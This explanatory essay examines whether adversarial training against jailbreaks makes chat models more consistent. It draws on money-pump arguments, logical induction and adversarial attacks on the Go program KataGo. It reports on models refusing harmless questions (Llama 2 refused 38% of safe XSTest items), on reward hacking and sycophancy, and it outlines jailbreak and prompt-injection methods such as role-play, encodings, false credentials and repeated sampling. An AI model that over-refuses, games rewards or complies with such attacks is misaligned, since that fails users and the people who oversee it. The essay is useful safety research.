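# Whether adversarial training against jailbreaks makes models more consistent decision-makers

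## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and the meanings of consistency

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that make it fail. Developers of chat models use it against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it normally refuses. The work usually goes in rounds. A person or a program finds attacks that succeed, the developer trains the model until they fail, and the search starts again on the retrained model.

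There are two views of what adversarial training does to a model beyond stopping the attacks in the training set. The first is that it also removes kinds of failures that never appeared in training, and that after enough rounds the model's decisions become consistent in general. This view borrows from an argument that a rational agent will come under pressure to make its preferences coherent if others can repeatedly exploit the contradictions in them. The second is that each round removes only the failures it trains against, and similar ones remain.

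People call a model "consistent" for giving the same answer to a reworded request, for following one rule across related requests, or for having preferences that fit together. A training method could produce any one of these without the others, so each needs its own definition and test.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how chat models are usually trained. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large quantity of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal assistant replies. After that, people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The chat model learns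 to refuse dangerous requests during these later stages, if the ideal replies to them are refusals and the raters prefer refusals too. It still retains what it learned in pre-training, and attackers can try to elicit it.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". It gives two reasons why hand-written jailbreaks work. Some use inputs that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover, such as requests in an encoding or a rare language. Others, such as role-play, set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. These seem to be different kinds of fault. Gaps in coverage tend to be patched one at a time, and there may be no end to them, but training could conceivably settle a conflict between two aims for a whole class of inputs at once.

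An attack family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way, such as machine-searched strings or role-play. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the forbidden behaviour, and it depends heavily on who is attacking. Adaptive attacks, which attackers develop against the defended model itself, are a harder test than a fixed set of attacks that predate the defence.

### A round of adversarial training

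OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training for a commercial product, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The attacks are prompt injections, which are related to jailbreaks but place the hostile instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads while doing something else. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write these injections. This attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the injection several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains updated agents against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, and resumes the search for more.

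This account gives some support to both predictions. The stated goal is general, that agents should ignore adversarial instructions and keep to what the user wants. The claimed result is narrower, better resistance to newly discovered strategies, and OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. But an endless series of rounds doesn't prove that each round fixes only specific attacks, because the attackers are improving too. The post reports no success rates from before and after a round, so it is good evidence of how the procedure runs but very little evidence of how far its effects reach.

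Other developers train without a live attacker, using a collection of attacks that have already worked. Both approaches have so far left gaps in the defences. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has worked on separate monitoring systems partly because current methods of training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough.

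### The formula, and who chooses the permitted set

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. It is easier to take in two steps, with $W$ for the worst-case loss on a single example:

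$$W(\theta, x, y) \;=\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct answer, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

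In the first line, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each example that does the most damage. In the second, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case damage low on average. In practice the two steps alternate, as in the find-and-repair round described earlier.

The trainer chooses $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel by a small amount, reasoning that the picture would still look the same to a person. If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero, no change inside $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Even inside $\mathcal{S}$, the guarantee depends on how far training lowers that loss. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, while the one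 for small colour photographs reached 46%.

So the objective guarantees nothing outside the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. Someone who expects a general change is assuming that the easiest way for a neural network to withstand the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$ is to learn something that also holds outside it. This empirical assumption may well be true for some choices of $\mathcal{S}$ and false for others.

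The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ is also much less natural with language models, where adding $\delta$ to $x$ becomes wrapping a request in other text, and $y$ becomes a refusal. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, that small pixel changes made sense as a limit for images because turning a cat into a dog changes the right label, and so isn't an attack. A harmful output is supposed never to occur, whatever the input, so there is no obvious limit to set. Some inputs that yield harmful text also don't count as attacks. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just supplied reveals no new weakness. In practice $\mathcal{S}$ is a list of known prompts, all the short strings that a search program can append, or whatever an attacking model comes up with. When a paper reports that training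 cut the attack success rate, the figure means little unless the reader knows which of these sets was used.

If every training example is a disguised harmful request and every correct answer is a refusal, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Rando and colleagues point out that any defence that refuses all requests is trivially safe but useless. Trainers therefore usually mix in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and train the model to answer them.

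### Three meanings of consistency

**Answer invariance** is giving the same answer to the same request whatever irrelevant text surrounds it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the clean prompt, which is the request on its own, from the wrapped prompt, which is the same request inside text meant to change the answer. A model fails at invariance if it correctly answers "4" when asked for the sum of two and two, but switches to "5" when the user mentions liking that answer. This failure is called sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is the same kind of failure when the model refuses the clean prompt but complies with the wrapped one.

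A model that helps build a bomb in response to both the clean prompt and the wrapped one is perfectly invariant, so invariance does not show that a model's answers are good. Irpan and colleagues warn that training a model to behave on wrapped prompts as it does on clean ones could make it consistently unsafe. They kept only the examples where the model had behaved safely to begin with.

**Rule consistency** means applying one rule to related requests, so that the model refuses harmful ones and answers harmless ones that look similar. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, each made by slightly editing a safe question. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes unsafe when "Python process" is changed to "person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38%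 of the safe questions. Without that prompt it refused fewer, but erratically. It would tell users how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but wouldn't help them beat a partner at checkers, calling this inappropriate.

No sensible rule about harm would treat those two requests that way. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. These models are long out of date, but *XSTest* questions remain in use and the diagnosis has held up. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless queries the closer their meaning was to cues that safety training had tied to refusing.

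The same test shows why invariance should be defined as ignoring only irrelevant context. Llama 2 refused to answer a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The game's name could count as surrounding text, but it makes the question harmless. A model that had learned to ignore everything around the alarming words would wrongly refuse this question every time.

A model has **preference coherence** if its choices fit one ranking of outcomes, without cycles or reversals caused by wording. Suppose a model picks the coast over the mountains for a holiday, the mountains over a city, and the city over the coast. No ranking can produce those choices. A money pump exploits such a cycle through a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. A reversal caused by wording occurs if the model accepts a flight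 described as having a 90% chance of arriving on time but turns down the same flight when the description mentions a 10% chance of delay. Researchers look for cycles by giving a model many pairs of options and checking whether its answers fit a single ranking.

### How they come apart

A model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent however the request is worded, in any language and after any amount of role-play, and still have circular preferences about holidays. Its adversarial training used a loss computed from refusals, which does not penalise circular preferences.

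A model can also have consistent preferences and still be jailbroken. Suppose a model always ranks refusing to help a poisoner above helping one. An attacker disguises a poisoner's request as chemistry homework, and the model helps. Its choice is consistent with its ranking, because it failed to recognize what the request was. A successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a model's preferences are incoherent, and making them more coherent would not stop this attack.

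Invariance also differs from rule consistency, since a model that refuses everything is invariant but has no useful rule. In the 2023 tests with *XSTest*, GPT-4 came fairly close to following one rule, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions and fully refusing only 6.4% of the safe ones. But the questions were plain single sentences with no wrapper, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have followed the rule under a jailbreak.

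A general change is most plausible across wrapped prompts and harmless look-alikes. If attack training teaches a model to recognise what a request is really for, the model should handle both better, since both depend on that recognition. Anyone making the argument from exploitation still has to show why this training would also make the model's preferences coherent.

### What would count as evidence

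Four kinds of measurement are relevant to the two predictions: success rates for attack families left out of training, responses to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, behaviour on tasks unrelated to refusal, and direct measurements of preferences.

Attack families left out of training come first because the local-patch view makes its sharpest prediction about them. If a developer trains only on machine-searched strings and role-play attacks then work as well as before, the repair was local. If they fail too, the training had a broader effect, at least on refusals. But that result needs a comparison, because attacks from an unfamiliar family can evidently fail without any training on attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence, at most loosely related to adversarial training, that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information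 between positions in the text. After training on plain harmful requests, requests in human-written jailbreak templates and requests with machine-searched strings, the defended model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. After training on the plain requests alone, it rejected 96.44%. Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, was about 10% in both cases. To credit the attack training, one would want to compare the model with a second one that had the same amount of training on refusing plain harmful requests, and preferably test both with adaptive attacks.

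Testing with harmless look-alikes helps detect a model that has merely become quicker to refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models with openly available weights and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied harmfully on 11.70% of the toxic ones. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 21 models, and the two automated judges agreed much better about over-refusal than about harm. The study also compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens to a single model under more training. It does show that neither rate can substitute for the other. This test supports the general-change view only if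 attack success falls while the model keeps answering the look-alikes.

Tests on unrelated tasks can show whether adversarial training affects more than refusal, for example whether a model that has learned to withstand jailbreaks also stops agreeing with a user's mistakes. If the training changed only how the model handles jailbreaks, it should agree with mistakes about as often as before. If the change was more general, it should do so less often. It could also do so more often. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that reliably suppressed reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, also amplified sycophancy.

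Measuring preferences would test the strong claim most directly, and preferences are the furthest from anything that jailbreak training optimises. The test would give a model the same pairs of options before and after several rounds of attack and repair, and count the preference cycles and the choices that reverse when the wording changes. It would also need a control model given an equal amount of ordinary training, because further training of any kind might make preferences more stable. Fewer cycles in the attacked model than in the control would support the idea that exploitation makes agents more coherent. If refusals held up against new attacks and preferences didn't change, the training would have done much more than fix individual vulnerabilities, but the test would provide no evidence for the argument about exploited agents.

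## The argument that being exploited makes an agent coherent

The argument that exploitation pushes an agent towards coherence relies on the money pump, which Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, credits to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who published it in the 1950s. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational, since a dealer can keep charging anyone who has them for trades until their money runs out. AI safety researchers use them to predict that advanced AI systems won't have circular preferences. Plenty of people are irrational and stay that way, so the prediction also requires some process that finds the fault and removes it.

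### From money pumps to predictions about AI

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to approximate rational economic behaviour. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent with such a function picks the act $a$ with the highest expected utility:

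$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here $S$ is the set of ways the world might be, $Cr(s)$ is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of what happens if the agent does $a$ in that state. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, is the most detailed critique of the argument. It illustrates the sum with a coin bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. On average the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility is the same calculation with utilities in place of pounds.

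Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, counts an agent as exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. It appeals to a theorem from economics, under which any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to such losses. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. This loss can happen without an adversary, but adversaries in a market and competing species have a reason to look for such faults, so markets and natural selection tend to make agents more rational.

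But Omohundro says that economics and evolution put pressure only on "behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting", so an irrationality that no rival has found can persist indefinitely. He expects an AI that is redesigning itself to go further, considering every possible vulnerability and removing those that don't take too many resources to fix.

In adversarial training against jailbreaks, developers search a chat model for the faults that attackers use. The model doesn't search its own decision-making for faults of every kind, as the self-redesigning machine would. The training is therefore much more like the market and natural selection, and Omohundro's account of those two cases predicts that it will fix little beyond the faults developers look for.

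Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a longer defence of coherence itself. In his example, an agent has circular preferences over pizza toppings. It prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, so it ends up with its original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice would have been strictly better. He notes that any of the six possible orderings of the toppings would have saved the penny, so the argument doesn't favour one topping over another.

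A consistent ranking isn't enough to prevent every loss of this kind. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She could have ranked oranges above apples the whole time and still lost the 3 apples, because she traded at inconsistent rates. Yudkowsky's general formula is that an agent that avoids shooting itself in the foot "in sense X" can be viewed as having "coherence property Y". Each property has its own kind of loss, so an agent that has learned to avoid the pizza loss may still trade at inconsistent rates.

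He also notes that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. So he claims only that a powerful AI will look at least approximately coherent to humans if they can't see it going in circles.

This reasoning assumes an agent that nobody can exploit and infers what its preferences must be like. A model in adversarial training, by contrast, has been exploited several times and repaired after each. The repairs might eventually make the model coherent, but the argument so far doesn't show that they will.

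### One agent and four repairs

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays 1 dollar for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer swaps it for C, then B, then A. The agent has A again, is 3 dollars poorer, and will make the same trades again. At least four different changes would stop this dealer from taking all its money.

| Repair | A new dealer offers A, B and C | Someone tries a second cycle, D, E and F | Side effects |
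|---|---|---|---|
| Rank A above B above C | Holds | Fails | None on other options |
| Refuse this dealer | Fails | Fails unless it is the same dealer | Loses this dealer's good offers |
| Refuse all trades | Holds | Holds | Can never improve its position |
| Never accept what is worse than something already turned down | Holds if the agent remembers | Holds if the agent remembers | Passes up some improvements |

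The agent's preferences change only in the first row. With C ranked last, an agent holding C will pay 2 dollars to trade up to A and then stop, having got something it prefers for its money. But its preferences among D, E and F are unchanged, and if those are circular, a dealer can still take 3 dollars from it each time it goes around the loop.

Under the rule in the last row, the agent gives up A and pays 1 dollar for C. The dealer then offers B. The agent prefers B to C, but it refuses because B is worse than A, which it has already turned down. It has spent 1 dollar and holds something it prefers to what it had. The rule names no particular option, so it applies in the same way to D, E and F. However, it depends on memory. If the agent forgets its history whenever it meets a new dealer, three dealers selling one swap each can take 3 dollars in total and leave it with A again. Chat models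 could plausibly have this weakness, since they often begin a conversation with no record of earlier ones.

Thornley (2023) proposed the rule in *There are no coherence theorems* for agents whose preferences have gaps. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday with a free breakfast to the same holiday without one, but has no preference between either of them and a new bicycle. It might swap the better holiday for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the worse holiday. Under Thornley's rule it refuses the second swap because it has already turned down something better, so it avoids the loss without deciding how the bicycle compares with the holidays. One can object that an agent that reliably refuses the worse holiday once it has the bicycle has in effect acquired a preference for the bicycle. That's a fair point if preference is defined purely by behaviour, but the refusal depends on what the agent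 has turned down before, and an agent with a different history would accept the swap.

So the repairs that protect the agent most widely leave its preferences just as circular. Only one repair makes some of them coherent, and it covers just three options. An observer who saw the agent avoid exploitation by every new dealer would therefore learn very little about whether its preferences are coherent.

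With more options, the gap between a local repair and a general one grows quickly. Twenty options make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and any triple might be circular. (If an agent has a strict preference in every pair, checking the triples is enough, because any longer cycle implies a circular triple.) Suppose a coin toss settles the agent's preference in each pair. Two of the eight possible results for a triple are circular, so we expect about 285 circular triples. Now a trainer picks 50 triples, no two of which share a pair, and reverses one preference at random in each circular one. Each reversal also affects the 17 other triples that contain the same pair, but it makes about as many of them circular as it fixes. About 272 of the 1,090 untrained triples, or a quarter, should therefore still be circular.

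A general repair would score each option and always choose the one with the higher score. This needs only 20 numbers and removes all 285 cycles. No real system has preferences set by coin tosses, so 285 isn't an estimate for any language model. But the example shows that a trainer could report complete success on the 50 trained triples while the total number of cycles fell by about 4%.

### Whether capable agents will avoid exploitation

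Bales disputes two claims that together imply that highly capable AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The first is that an agent can avoid exploitation only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, called axioms. The second is that highly capable AI will avoid exploitation.

The first axiom, completeness, requires that the agent can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that an agent which prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option. Continuity requires that an agent which ranks A over B over C will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is low enough, and will keep B if that chance is high enough. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity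 and independence, but not for continuity. The closest case for continuity is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of C, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That may be foolish, but nobody can guarantee that the agent loses overall.

Thornley's more basic objection is that no theorem shows that agents will satisfy the axioms. The theorems show only that an agent that does satisfy them will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. The claim that agents will satisfy them comes from money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent will trade. Those assumptions may be false, and one of them fails for an agent that follows Thornley's rule about rejected options.

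Bales addresses whether capable AI will avoid exploitation at all by observing that successful institutions often don't. Company boards commonly decide by majority vote, and a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each member's preferences are consistent. Competition hasn't stopped boards from voting this way. Presumably such cycles do them little harm in practice, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

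He thinks the same could hold for AI. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier reply to Omohundro, also points out that an agent that others could exploit in theory may not be exploited much in practice. Repairing a weakness takes effort that could have gone into something more useful. Fully maximising expected utility is also computationally intractable unless the agent uses a coarse model of the world.

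Bales points out that coherent preferences don't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of it. Fraudsters supply false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the other party. Neither depends on anyone having cyclic preferences. The poisoner who jailbreaks a model by posing as a chemistry student is a fraudster of this kind, and training could make the model better at spotting him without changing the structure of its preferences.

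Bales accepts as plausible a weaker claim, that pressure from exploitation may push an AI towards coherence, especially in situations it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds that since developers currently apply this pressure in a training environment, one might expect the effect in similar environments. On this view, jailbreak training should improve coherence in situations similar to the training attacks, and improve it less as situations become less similar, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly the improvement declines.

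Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise presents the coherence argument cautiously, as a reason why systems with some goal-directedness may become more goal-directed over time. The argument gives the direction of this change but not its speed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from her research group AI Impacts, also considers how to tell whether a loss has occurred. A traveller who pays an airline to fly out and then to fly back ends up at home with less money, but the airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip. Similarly, the agent that paid 3 dollars to get back to A might have enjoyed the swapping.

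Taken to its limit, this reasoning makes coherence meaningless, because any behaviour fits some utility function. We can avoid this by specifying beforehand what the agent wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that coherence arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might frustrate. It is far from obvious what those preferences are for a chat model.

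### Logical induction and the breadth of the exploiters

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one setting in which resistance to exploitation provably produces many kinds of coherence at once. The paper is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 dollar if it is true. A separate process gradually publishes proofs. Traders are computer programs that take the prices as input and output what to buy and sell. The paper allows every efficient trader, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are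 bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Each coherence property can be proved by describing a trader who would profit if it failed. Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 90 cents. A trader buys one share of each, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so the trader is certain to gain 10 cents. Repeating this forever would bring unlimited gains, so in the long run the two prices must add up to a dollar. Or suppose the price of a statement swings forever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 each time, so the price must eventually settle down. By similar arguments, the reasoner must learn to recognize patterns among provable statements, often long before the proofs appear.

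Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a reasoner. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of possible traders, gives each a limited budget, combines them into one large firm, and searches for prices at which that firm can make almost no profit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it proves that a logical inductor is possible.

The result depends on how broad the class of traders is. The reasoner faces every trader in the class rather than generalising from a few to the rest. If the class contained only traders who deal in a statement and its negation, prices could still swing forever, as long as the prices of the two statements added up to a dollar. So the theorem is no evidence that defending against a narrow set of exploiters makes an agent broadly coherent.

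A fixed list of known jailbreaks is nothing like this class. An attacking model that keeps inventing new prompts comes closer, because developers needn't foresee everything it will try. But even an attacker that could find every possible jailbreak would be rewarded for different things than the traders are. A trader can profit from a mistake about any statement, while a jailbreaker succeeds only when the model produces forbidden output. A cycle in the model's preferences about holidays never leads to forbidden output, so widening the search for jailbreaks doesn't help expose it.

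The market also can't avoid losses by refusing to trade. It must post prices and honour them, so it has to get the prices right. A model that faces only jailbreaks can avoid errors by always refusing, like the agent that makes no trades. If training also includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, the model has to avoid refusing those as well as complying with harmful ones. In that respect, adversarial training becomes more like logical induction.

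The comparison is also limited because logical induction concerns beliefs, and a reasoner with perfectly coherent beliefs could still have circular preferences. In addition, logical induction guarantees only that total losses stay finite, whereas even one successful jailbreak might be unacceptable.

### Carrying the argument over to jailbreaks

For jailbreak training to do what money pumps are supposed to do, four premises would have to hold:

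1. A successful jailbreak reveals an inconsistency in the model's decisions.
2. Training penalises that inconsistency.
3. The network's easiest repair is a general one.
4. Consistent refusal spreads to the model's preferences about other things.

Whether a jailbreak reveals an inconsistency depends on whether the text it adds is relevant to how the model should respond. Suppose a model won't tell an anonymous user what dose of a painkiller is fatal, but does tell a user who claims to work for a hospital's poisons service. It may be following a single rule that clinicians get this information and strangers don't. If the claim is false, the model was deceived about the facts. Now suppose the model refuses the plain question but answers when a meaningless string of characters follows it. No sensible rule about harm could make the string relevant, so the model is being inconsistent. The premise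 that jailbreaks reveal inconsistency is therefore strongest for strings found by automated search. It is weaker for role-play and invented credentials, where the added text often bears on what the user is asking or why.

Some jailbreaks succeed without a wrapper. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might comply with a harmful request 1 time in 100. An attacker who sends the identical request 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (assuming the attempts are independent). The model has given different answers to the same question, but the attacker found only a low rate of failure. A model with the same 1% rate on every wording would be equally vulnerable.

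A bigger problem with the claim that training penalises inconsistency is that a jailbroken model may not have lost anything by its own preferences. The agent in a money pump loses dollars it wants, whereas the training loss only measures distance from the refusal the developer wants. Suppose training rewards refusal, and three models each receive a harmful request twice, once plainly and once wrapped in a jailbreak. The first complies both times, the second refuses only the plain request, and the third refuses both. The first model is perfectly consistent but gets the largest penalty, while the inconsistent second model gets a smaller one. Training pushes models towards refusal, and it makes them more consistent only because refusing every time is one way of being consistent.

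Any of the six possible orderings of three pizzas would protect an agent from being exploited by the pizza dealers. But adversarial training on harmful requests allows only one ordering, with refusal above compliance, and would keep penalising a model that preferred compliance even if its preferences were coherent.

A defender of the argument can reply that pressure doesn't have to work through the agent's own values. Natural selection removes exploitable behaviour whether or not the animal cares about being exploited, and gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its training loss) could do the same. This reply is right that training can suppress the behaviour attackers elicited, but it gives up the link between the agent's loss and its incoherence, which was the reason to expect coherence. Prompt injection against an agent with a task is closer to the original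 argument. If a hostile web page makes a shopping agent buy the wrong thing, the agent has failed at its own task, and not only at refusing what the developer wanted it to refuse.

The claim about the easiest repair has to be tested against the training experiments, and the four repairs suggest what to look for. A network that learns to spot one role-play template is like an agent that refuses to trade with one dealer. A network that refuses whenever a request mentions poison is like an agent that refuses nearly all trades in that area. There is a reasonable case that varied attacks favour a better repair. A network may be able to store 50 separate patches, but with enough attacks a single rule covering all of them could be easier to learn, just as 20 scores are simpler than a list of corrections to 1,140 triples. However, blanket refusal is also a single rule, and a very simple one. Which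 of these gradient descent finds probably depends on the attacks, the harmless examples mixed in with them, and what the network could already do.

Even a general repair to refusal might not change the model's other preferences. It would change them only if the network used some of the same machinery for both. That could be the case, since a single set of weights produces all of a model's choices. But the network could equally learn a separate check that runs before an answer goes out and leaves everything else alone. The agent with Thornley's rule has a check of this sort. The rule prevents dealers from trading it around the loop, but the agent still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

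## Go programs retrained against the opponents that beat them

The board game Go provides a simpler test than a chat model of whether a network's easiest repair is a general one. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

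Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, gave several reasons to expect adversarial training to work well in Go. The best programs play far above human level. Attackers can only make legal moves, so they have many fewer options than someone attacking a language model, who can type any text. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so in principle a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. The main known attack is easy enough to understand that people can recognise it, carry it out themselves and teach beginners how to stop it.

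### An opponent trained to beat one program

These experiments use KataGo, an open-source program that was the strongest publicly available at the time. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a list of promising moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out some of those moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself. The network plays better with search than alone, so it is trained to imitate its play with search, which makes the two together stronger again.

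Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so its training rewarded beating that one program rather than playing Go well. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones with more search.

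The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary set up positions in which KataGo passed while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

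Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a completely different method, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

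The adversary is a poor player. *Human games*, a companion page to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, convincingly beat the adversary. People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The weakness is therefore a general error in evaluating one kind of shape, and players can exploit it without memorising a sequence of moves.

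KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a forum post, which luigi quoted in *Ars Technica article about go* on another Go forum. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may do something like walk along it in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A loop has no ends, so the walk would count the same liberties several times and make a group in serious danger look very safe. Wu estimated that such a method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural games, so ordinary training puts hardly any pressure on the network to learn a better one.

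### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adversarial training. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The training stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the defended networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

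Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much adversarial training. They report in their introduction that retraining the original adversary raised its win rate against a defended network from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. The introduction doesn't give the amount of search behind that figure, and the win rates they report for deep search are lower. One retrained cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

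They also found an attack that doesn't use a loop. The new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. It gets KataGo to offer two stones for capture where KataGo would then need to take one stone back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and offering the stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

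After the researchers told Wu about the attack, he checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. This suggests that training against cyclic attacks didn't create the weakness. It had probably been there for a long time, and the training did not fix it.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong loop. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

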